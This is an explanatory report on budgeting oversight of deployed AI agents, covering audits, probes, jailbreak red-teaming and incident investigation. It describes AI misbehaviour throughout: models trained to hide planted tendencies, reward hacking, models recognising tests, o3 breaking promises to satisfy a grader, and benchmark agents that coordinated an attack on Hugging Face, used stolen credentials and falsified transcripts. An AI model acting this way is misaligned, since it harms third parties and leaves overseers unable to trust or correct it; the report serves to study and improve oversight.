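Unlike these tests, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what happens when a cheap score decides how much human attention each case gets and researchers follow the cases afterwards. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

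According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is very close to the measured fall in workload.

| Result | Two readers for everyone | Readers assigned with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
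| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Change in reading workload | | −44% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three analyses of the trial. The rise in detection was statistically clear, but the fall in interval cancers (those found between screenings) was not, with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that the new method was no worse on this measure, and it was not. Less reading did not lead to more missed cancers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to shift human attention towards the riskiest cases.

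In the AI-supported group, screening found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the other detections may have been slow-growing cancers that would have appeared years later, and some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so we can't tell from it how many of the additional detections helped the women. Deployers should be similarly cautious about assuming that catching more violations prevents more harm.

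The software in the trial also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes. That help may account for much of the improvement, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of sending riskier cases to two people. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated the two effects by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. Examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this did better than conventional reading. That design is closer to the advice to hide a monitor's score until a reviewer has reached a verdict.

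The comparison with AI oversight is weakest for low-scoring cases. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so if the AI scored one too low, the woman lost only the second reader. In the invented deployment, most tasks with no warning get no reader, so a problem the cheap check misses will usually go unreviewed. The trial supports using a score to choose between one reader and two, but it provides no direct evidence for choosing between one and none, which is the choice a deployer faces for about 95% of its tasks.

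Missed cancers also tend to come to light later. A woman develops symptoms, a biopsy settles the diagnosis, and researchers can count the case against the screening that missed it. But a client whom an AI agent wrongly turned down may never find out why, and two reviewers may disagree about whether the agent broke a rule. Without something like an interval cancer rate, a deployer that cut its reading by 44% could tell whether it was missing more problems only by paying people to read a random sample of the low-scoring tasks.

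Finally, training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid setting it off, so a risk score that once sorted transcripts well may later sort them badly. This differs from medical screening, where tumours do not change in response to a hospital's screening method.

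## What do deep audits find that reading transcripts does not?

A transcript shows what an agent did in one situation. Suppose the bank's model treats applicants unfairly only when they come from one small country, and nobody from that country applied this month. Reviewers could read all 100,000 transcripts without making a mistake and still miss the problem. An auditor can invent such an applicant and see what the model does.

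Testing a model for hidden tendencies in this way is one kind of deep audit. Auditors may also attack a safeguard to learn how much effort it takes to get past it, or reconstruct a past incident. These jobs need different people and access, and their costs vary widely.

### Examining a model for hidden tendencies

An audit for hidden tendencies should describe something the model tends to do and give examples. It is hard to know how often such audits succeed, because nobody has a list of a real model's hidden tendencies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models with deliberately planted tendencies.

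Researchers made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each version one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in many ordinary conversations, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only when a relevant subject comes up. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to hide it, using a weaker method on half of them and a stronger one on the rest.

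The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the target model, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested the effect of adding other tools, with 16 runs per target model for each set of tools.

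| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
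| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent received the answers all at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped only in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that had helped on easier models often reduced the success rate on models with the stronger training against confessing.

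Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's results. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't separate the useful output from the noise or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A human expert might do better with the same tools, so these findings are weak evidence against the usefulness of interpretability to skilled auditors. They are encouraging for a customer who has only black-box access, although some vendors' interfaces may not allow the three best techniques.

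The 58% success rate is an average over very different models. The rates were 87% and 83% for the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% for the models trained on example conversations. A deployer doesn't know which group its own model resembles, so it should plan for the lower figure.

The difference matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the bank believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden tendency, and that follow-up tests would rule out every wrong guess. A clean result lowers that chance to 4.5% if the audit finds 58% of such tendencies, but only to 7.1% if it finds 31%.

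Repeating the same audit may not help much. With chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the records of automated test conversations, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A deployer that can afford two audits should therefore probably use a different method for each.

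A reviewer also has to check the audit's guesses. Reading 20 transcripts for each of ten guesses would cost the hypothetical deployer $2,000 on top of the audit. *AuditBench* can't show how many of these investigations would be wasted on a harmless model, because all 56 of its models have something to find.

A further problem is that real models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes tests the company ran with OpenAI for early signs of scheming, and cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise such tests complicates the results. An audit that finds no problems may therefore show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

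Transcripts of ordinary work are less exposed to this problem, and they include situations that no auditor thought to create. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Her method uses reasoning models to look for signs of trouble in users' responses. A bank could apply a similar method to clients' complaints, which might reveal a failure that neither the bank nor its auditors had considered.

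### Expensive to develop, cheap to run

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes to detect reward hacking from a model's activations. The probes caught cases that language models missed when monitoring the agents' reasoning text, and also worked on data unlike their training examples.

The researchers began with simple, artificial coding examples and looked for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied cheating. They used a method called difference in means:

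Direction = average activations in examples with cheating − average activations in examples without it

The result is a list of numbers, one for each activation, which a linear probe can use as its weights. A high score from the probe means that the model's internal state resembles its state in the cheating examples.

A pattern found this way might reflect a quirk of the coding examples, so the researchers checked which passages of internet text activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The only thing these passages have in common with the coding examples is that they are about cheating, which is good evidence that the pattern has a broader meaning.

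The probes' results are harder to apply to a bank. Goodfire tested three open-weight models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, which a bank might not count as violations. When so many runs are bad, as in METR's collection of transcripts, even a mediocre probe's flags would mostly be right. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-positive rate on ordinary work, preferably from someone other than the seller.

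Goodfire and *AuditBench* also used interpretability for different tasks. The *AuditBench* agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, while Goodfire's researchers already knew they wanted to detect reward hacking and could make examples of it. Interpretability seems more useful today for recognising a known problem than for finding a new one, although two studies of such different tasks aren't enough to establish this.

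Developing a probe takes specialists, access to the model's activations and a lot of research. Goodfire's work has 18 named authors. But running a finished probe takes hardly any computation. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, and a simple probe that reads 8,000 activations adds 8,000 more.

Suppose the invented deployer can read its model's activations and pays specialists $40,000 to develop a probe as accurate as its language-model monitor. The monitor costs $9,000 a month, so the probe would pay for itself in about four and a half months. If the deployer replaces the model after three months and the probe doesn't work on the new one, the probe will have cost over $13,000 a month, more than the monitor. For a deployer with a million tasks a month, the monitor would cost $90,000 a month and the same probe would pay for itself in about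 two weeks.

### Red-teaming a safeguard

Auditors who attack a safeguard produce a list of weaknesses for the developer to fix and a rough measure of how hard they are to find. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report the number of weaknesses and the effort needed to find them for successive versions of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted a serious weakness when an attack succeeded on more than five.

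| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Average hours to find one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 27 |
| One classifier reading whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 100 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 33 |

The hours are not fully comparable, because the figures for the first two systems cover only attacks that worked on all eight questions (four for the first system and one for the second), while the figure for the third covers every serious weakness.

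Testers needed about 53,000 queries per weakness against the previous generation and about 114,000 against either newer system. The newer systems are probably harder to break, but the counts are small. If one of the newer systems had been as weak as the previous generation, testers would have found about four weaknesses on average in the 226,000 queries they ran against it, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

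A short test can find no weaknesses even when a safeguard has some. If a safeguard has the third system's rate of 0.00878 weaknesses per thousand queries, a team that submits 100,000 queries has a 42% chance of finding none. The team would need about 341,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Both figures are approximate because they are calculated as if queries were independent, while testers build on their earlier attempts.

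A deployer also can't work out the price of finding a weakness from the average hours, because the average leaves out people who worked on the same safeguard and found nothing, and the buyer has to pay for their time too. At $167 an hour, the rate implied by the invented $40,000 audit, 33 hours would cost about $5,500, not counting that unsuccessful work.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, which starts with a probe. None found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. At $167 an hour, that testing would cost about $283,000, as much as seven of the invented audits, and would use up the deployer's whole budget for more than five months.

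The testers' skill matters as well as their hours. Nobody in the bounty programme, which paid testers for successful attacks, fully defeated the third system on all eight questions. More expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort. A deployer that buys a red-team exercise should ask who will do the testing, especially if it plans to rely on a report that no attack succeeded.

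Testers can attack many safeguards with only black-box access, but auditing a company's internal monitoring requires much deeper access. Rein and Kaufman needed OpenAI's code, monitor settings and internal documents to find the unmonitored agent activity, a gap that reading transcripts would not reveal.

### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

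Each transcript recorded only one agent's part in the attack, so no one could understand the attack from a single transcript. The investigators matched more than 70,000 messages and files to the agents that had written and read them, which showed how the agents divided up the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to one agent acting as a coordinator.

The investigators also identified a likely cause. Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark scored them. A monitor could have flagged all 700 attackers without revealing the flaw in the benchmark. OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks, which should do more good than reviewing the attackers one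 by one.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, and OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of computing as free credits. If they worked eight-hour days, their time on site would cost about $24,000 at the invented rate of $167 an hour. That excludes any preparation or writing they did elsewhere. On these figures, the computing cost about 17 times as much as the on-site labour.

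The investigators expanded and revised their report after reading more transcripts. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 of the eventual 1,300. OpenAI had selected those 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show what the other agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

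The investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, but had serious doubts about the agents' work. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

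Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change in a way that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Errors like this are worse than random ones because they all make the agents look better than they were.

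GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A deployer that uses one model as both agent and investigator runs the same risk, and should have people check some of the original records.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But people could not have read so much in the time available, and other incidents involve far more material. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. Human review at $10 a transcript would cost $4.8 billion, and even an AI reader at 9 cents a transcript would cost $43 million. For an incident that size, investigators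 need something as cheap as a probe or a keyword search to decide which transcripts to read.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not test whether the main model involved would do the same again in a similar situation, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A larger budget would not have solved this. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what effect they had. Only the developer can make this possible, so a customer whose rented agent caused an incident would need the developer's cooperation.

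### Cost per system, and when findings expire

A human review costs $10 whether the deployer handles a thousand tasks a month or a million, and it covers one task. A deep audit examines something that many tasks share, such as a model or a monitor. The *AuditBench* agent writes the same 25,000 tokens whether the model it examines has ten users or ten million. The cost per task therefore depends on how much work the system does before the findings go out of date:

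Audit cost per task = price of the audit ÷ number of tasks completed while its findings hold

| How long the findings hold | Cost per task at 100,000 tasks a month | Cost per task at 2 million tasks a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 40 cents | 2 cents |
| 3 months | 13 cents | 0.7 cents |
| 12 months | 3.3 cents | 0.2 cents |

At the smaller volume, an audit that stays valid for only a month takes 40 of the 50 cents the hypothetical deployer can spend on each task. At the larger volume, the same audit costs almost nothing per task. Incident investigations follow this pattern less closely because their cost grows with the number of records to examine, but that number depends on the size of the incident, and unrelated tasks add little to it.

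Deployers that use the same model can also share an audit. If a thousand of them split the $40,000, each pays $40. The shared findings would cover the model, but not each deployer's own instructions, permissions and monitoring. For example, a clean audit of the model would not show whether the bank's agents can approve payments without a second signature.

In practice, the developer usually has to arrange an audit of the model's internals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI pays for computing but not for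 Transluce's work, so Transluce covers the salaries.

Customers can benefit from such an audit without paying for it, but they may see only part of the results. OpenAI must approve the audit staff and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions seriously affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

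A weakness that auditors demonstrate remains until someone fixes it, but a clean result becomes less reliable with each change to the system, even if nobody knows whether the change introduced a problem. Deployers should therefore record the exact model version, its permissions and the monitor's settings with every clean result.

A finding can go out of date before anyone publishes it. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, when the company was already changing it, and METR published their account on October 22. The invented deployer's agents would have completed about 300,000 tasks in those three months. OpenAI also gives outside testers early versions of its models, so their results may not fully apply to the released version.

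Retraining can make a tendency harder to detect without removing it. In *AuditBench*, the same 14 behaviours were harder to find after the stronger training against confessing. If an audit finds a tendency in one version of a model and the same audit finds nothing in the next, the developer may have fixed the problem or taught the model to hide it. To find out which, the auditors would need to put the new version in situations that used to trigger the behaviour and watch what it does.

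Clean results can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Attackers develop new techniques, and a deployer may give its agents kinds of work that the auditors never tested. If the bank audited its agents when they only checked identities, it needs a new audit before they start approving loans.

Some audit findings remain useful after the audited system is retired. OpenAI no longer runs the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so what the investigators learned about its tendencies may not apply to any model in use. But impossible tasks could lead other agents to cheat too, and any company that tests agents can check its own benchmarks for such tasks.

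## Does the rate of auditing change what gets reported?

In the calculations so far, the model admits 60% of its violations whether people review 500 tasks or 5,000. A tax office can't assume that taxpayers are equally honest at every audit rate, because they decide what to declare partly by how likely an audit is. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s and have worked out which reports an auditor should check, and how often, when the person reporting has something to lose.

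### Reports that trigger an audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two people who share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome. For example, an investor funds a business whose profit only the owner knows, and verifying it costs money. If any given report must either always or never trigger an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The owner pays a fixed sum, and the books are audited only if the owner reports a bad year and asks to pay less.

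Auditors check the reports that benefit the person making them. An owner gains by pretending that a good year was bad but has no reason to pretend the opposite, so auditors check reports of bad years. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, since people don't claim for small losses and the insurer checks the larger ones.

Townsend also gave an example in which random audits do better. If every report of a bad year leads to an audit, an owner who lies about a good year is certain to lose everything. That threat is more than enough to deter lying, so the investor can skip a few audits without making lying worthwhile. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that the advantage of random audits is very general. In their model, the best policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

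### When honesty pays

How often does the auditor have to check? Suppose a false report gains g. An auditor checks a share p of reports and recognises every false one. Someone whose false report comes to light gives back g and also pays a penalty F. On average, a false report then gains:

(1 − p) × g − p × F

An honest report gains nothing, so honesty pays when this average is zero or less, which means:

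p ≥ g ÷ (g + F)

Suppose the bank rents its agents from a vendor, and the contract requires the vendor to report every violation it knows about and refund $1,000 for each. Hiding a violation saves the vendor $1,000 unless the bank finds it, in which case the vendor owes the refund plus a $9,000 penalty. The bank then has to check at least $1,000 ÷ $10,000, or 10%, of the tasks so that hiding violations doesn't save the vendor money on average. With a larger penalty, the bank could check fewer tasks.

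| Penalty on top of the refund | Share of tasks the bank must check | Cost for 100,000 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| $9,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| $19,000 | 5% | $50,000 |
| $99,000 | 1% | $10,000 |

Gary Becker argued in 1968 for combining high penalties with few checks. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, build on his argument and cap the penalty at roughly what the offender owns. A small vendor that couldn't pay $99,000 would have less to fear than the last row of the table assumes.

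The condition applies to the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance of a check when reviewers miss violations. If reviewers recognise 70% of violations, the bank has to check about 14% of tasks instead of 10%.

### A smaller penalty for owning up

In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, someone who reports their own violation pays the sanction they would have faced on average if they had kept quiet. With a 10% chance of detection and a total sanction of $10,000, that is $1,000. The bank's contract already follows this rule. A violation costs the vendor $1,000 on average whether or not the vendor reports it, so the scheme deters violations as well as one without self-reports. The bank saves money because it no longer has to check the tasks in which the vendor has reported a violation.

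The saving depends on how common violations are. If the vendor admits all 1,000 violations, the bank checks 10% of the other 99,000 tasks and saves 100 reviews, or $1,000 out of $100,000. Kaplow and Shavell also show how to include the cost of processing reports. Each admission saves the bank an average of $1 in reviews, but the bank must then collect a refund it would otherwise have collected only 10% of the time. If collecting a refund costs more than about $1.11, the scheme costs the bank more than it saves.

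The case for self-reports is much stronger when the alternative is a $40,000 investigation. Suppose client records have leaked and the bank doesn't know which of its suppliers is responsible. If the responsible supplier admits it, the bank doesn't have to search. Kaplow and Shavell also note that an early report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and the bank would benefit in the same way from hearing about a leak before anyone misuses the records. But self-reports save little when the authority watches everyone anyway, as police posted at a roadside do. An automated monitor that reads every transcript costs the same however many violations the vendor admits.

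Kaplow and Shavell find that the audit rate should be highest for people who report nothing and fall as the admitted harm rises. Someone who admits a minor violation may be covering up a serious one, but people who admit the most harmful acts need no audit because they have nothing worse to hide. If the refund were $200 for a minor violation and $1,000 for a serious one, and the total sanction for lying stayed at $10,000, the bank would check 10% of tasks with no report, about 8% of those with a minor admission and none of those with a serious one.

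This is nearly the opposite of the earlier advice to read every admission first. In the economic model nobody confesses falsely, so checking a confession reveals nothing. In the invented deployment, 62% of admissions are false alarms, and people read them to find the real violations and repair the damage. A deployer should therefore start with the admissions if it wants to catch violations, but concentrate on tasks without an admission if it wants to deter a vendor from hiding them.

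Heavy penalties also make false accusations expensive. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of clean tasks, the bank's 9,900 checks would produce 99 undeserved penalties of $10,000 each, or $990,000 a month. Kaplow and Shavell point out that in their model everyone who pays the full penalty is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed. The bank should pay $990 for a second person to read the 99 flagged tasks before it charges anyone.

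Later models add constraints that deployers also face. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an auditor who can examine only a fixed number of people, and the best scheme still includes random audits aimed at certain reports. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012) considers a taxpayer whose low income may at some point rise permanently. The best plan begins auditing only after the taxpayer has reported low income for long enough. By the same reasoning, a vendor that has reported no violations for a year deserves more checks than one that has reported none for a week.

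### A tax experiment in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to test how people respond to audits. In 2007 the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them, who did not know about the audit when they filed. It did not audit the other half, even if their returns would normally have prompted an audit. The experiment's audits took up 21% of the authority's audit resources that year.

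The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves about a month before the filing deadline. A third of the employees learned that their return would certainly be audited, a third that it had a 50% chance of being audited, and the rest received no letter. Anyone who had already filed could still change their return.

Employers, banks and other third parties report most Danish income directly to the tax authority. Taxpayers alone report the rest, such as earnings from self-employment. The published version of the study describes the evasion that the audits found as close to zero for income reported by third parties and substantial for income reported only by taxpayers. A working paper with the same title (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) gives the rates for each.

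| | Third parties also report it | Only the taxpayer reports it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all income | 95% | 5% |
| Share evaded | 0.3% | 37% |
| Effect of an earlier audit | None found | People declared more |
| Effect of a warning letter | None found | People declared more |

On these figures, more than four-fifths of the evasion came from the 5% of income that nobody else reported. The true rates are probably higher, since even a thorough audit misses some evasion. The 2010 working paper also reports that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect, so the rate of auditing did change what these taxpayers reported. The letters went only to employees, though, so the experiment can't show how self-employed people would have responded.

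The simple honesty condition predicts more cheating than the audits found. The Danish tax authority normally audits 4.2% of taxpayers a year. If that were everyone's chance of detection, evasion would be profitable unless the fine were about 23 times the evaded tax, yet Danish fines are rare because it is hard to distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. Kleven and colleagues explain the difference by letting the chance of detection depend on what the taxpayer hides. Leaving out a salary is almost certain to fail because a computer compares the return with the employer's report, but leaving out cash earnings usually works.

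A bank can copy the comparison with third-party records more easily than it can copy the threat of an audit. Its payment system records whether a second person signed, and its mail server records what was sent outside the bank. A program could compare every self-report with these records at little cost, and would find false reports even if the agent had no reason to fear an audit. The agent must be unable to alter the records, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of some transcripts. The comparison can't check whether an agent judged an applicant fairly, because no outside record would show that.

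### What does a model have to lose?

Taxpayers who misreport keep the money or pay a fine, but a deployed model with fixed weights gains nothing from a false report and loses nothing when an auditor finds one, because the next task runs on the same weights. If the bank secretly raised its audit rate from 5% to 50%, the model's reports would not change. Audits can affect the reports only if a developer uses the results in training, or if the model infers from its instructions or surroundings that somebody may check its work.

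In training, the honesty condition applies to rewards instead of money. Suppose a model earns one extra point by hiding a violation, and loses that point and four more if an audit finds it. Hiding then raises the model's average reward unless audits cover at least 20% of the training tasks. It gains the model half a point on average at a 10% audit rate, so training encourages it, but loses half a point at 30%, so training discourages it. This works even if the model has no information about the audit rate, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward.

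Becker's combination of rare audits and heavy penalties is less suited to training models than to deterring people. A person can reason about a fine they have never paid, but a model in training learns mostly from penalties it receives. If audits cover 1% of tasks and a model hides 100 violations, there is a 37% chance that none would be audited, and training would then reward all of them.

Confession training, described earlier, goes further than Kaplow and Shavell's proposal by not penalizing admissions at all. The model then has less reason to hide a violation, but no new reason to avoid committing one.

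### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that training can also make a model sensitive to what it believes about oversight. The researchers wanted to know whether models pursue what their developers intend or what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually call for the same behaviour.

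The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of behavior to imitate.

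Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran this test on two versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, taken from early and late in a single training run that included no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
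|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also compared preferences about coding style across 14 tests. The models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

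Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, though its size varied. In one comparison of coding styles, the training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for one open-weight model, and from 2 to 15 for another.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor used during deployment as a kind of grader, so a model like the late version of o3 might treat the bank's auditors as graders too. But they changed what the model believed the grader wanted, not how often it believed anyone checked. Their results therefore show that oversight can affect how a model with fixed weights behaves, but not whether raising an audit rate from 1% to 10% would make its reports more honest.

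### Should a deployer announce its audits?

If models respond to the prospect of an audit, telling them about it could be very cheap oversight, because it only takes a sentence in their instructions. If that sentence raised the share of violations that the invented model admits from 60% to 90%, reviewers could confirm 300 more violations for about $3,000. Finding the same number by randomly checking tasks where the model admitted nothing would cost about $738,000. A large effect is at least plausible, because the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

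Announcing the audit rate could also backfire. The Danish letters mentioned audit rates of 50% and 100%, far above the usual 4.2%, but the invented deployer can review only 5% of its tasks. A model that had every answer graded during training may behave as if someone is always checking, and it would learn from an honest announcement that nobody reads 95% of its work. A false claim that people check everything might work until the model came across evidence against it.

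A model may also treat the announcement as a test. Højmark and colleagues taught the models about the grader through training documents partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test and behave as the evaluator seems to want. An announcement could therefore improve reports only in situations that look like tests.

Some violations go unreported because the model hasn't recognised them, and no audit rate will change that. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin.

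The comparison with taxpayers therefore works well for the vendor, which pays refunds and penalties, and poorly for the model. A deployer can reasonably try an announcement, but it should justify additional audits by the violations they catch and the rates they measure, not by the hope that they will make the model more honest.

### Keeping some audits out of training

Once a developer trains a model on audit results, the same kind of audit is no longer an independent measure of the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank's reviewers always notice missing approvals but never notice client data hidden in attachments. In the first month, the agents skip 700 approvals and hide client data in attachments 300 times. After the developer trains the model to avoid whatever the reviewers flagged, missing approvals fall to 100, but hidden leaks rise to 500.

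The reviewers see violations fall by 86%, from 700 to 100. The true total has fallen by only 40%, from 1,000 to 600, and the more harmful kind has become more common. Reading new transcripts wouldn't correct the mistake, because the reviewers would miss the leaks in those too.

Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern that training in general may teach a model what earns reward in particular settings without changing what it does elsewhere. They point to earlier anti-scheming training, which generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

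A deployer should therefore keep one detection method, as well as a set of cases, out of training. The bank could compare outgoing messages with its mail server's records, or hire a second team with different instructions. In either case, it should never share the results with anyone who trains the model. In the example, the mail server's records would show the leaks rising from 300 to 500. The bank can still repair the damage from each violation it finds this way.

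Withholding a few random reviews from the developer isn't enough to track how honestly the model reports its violations. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about ten violations, and if the model admitted six of them, the true share it admits could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. With 5,000 tasks and 30 of 50 violations admitted, the range is still 45% to 74%. A deployer that sends half its random reviews to the developer may keep too few to detect a serious decline in honesty.

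Suppose the developer trains on the reported tasks, where reviewers confirm 600 violations a month, and holds back all the random reviews of silent tasks. The audit rate for silent tasks in the honesty condition would then be zero during training. If the developer penalised the model for the 600 violations, training would teach it to stop admitting violations, because it would lose reward only when it admitted one. The developer would have to reward admissions separately, or train on tasks it built itself, where it already knows whether the model broke a rule.

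A customer that only rents a model has less control over this. It should check whether the developer is allowed to train on its transcripts and its reviewers' verdicts. It can also weaken its own measurements if it rewrites the agents' instructions after each audit until the reviewers stop finding problems, because the agents may then have learned only what those reviewers notice.

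## How should a fixed budget be split?

A deployer should move money between checks until the last dollar spent on each one prevents the same expected harm. If another dollar of human review would prevent $3 of harm and another dollar of auditing would prevent $1, some of the auditing money should go to review. Moving money this way usually narrows the gap, because reviewers read the most suspicious transcripts first, so the later ones are less likely to contain a violation.

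Harm prevented per dollar = chance of finding a problem × harm prevented by finding it ÷ price of the check

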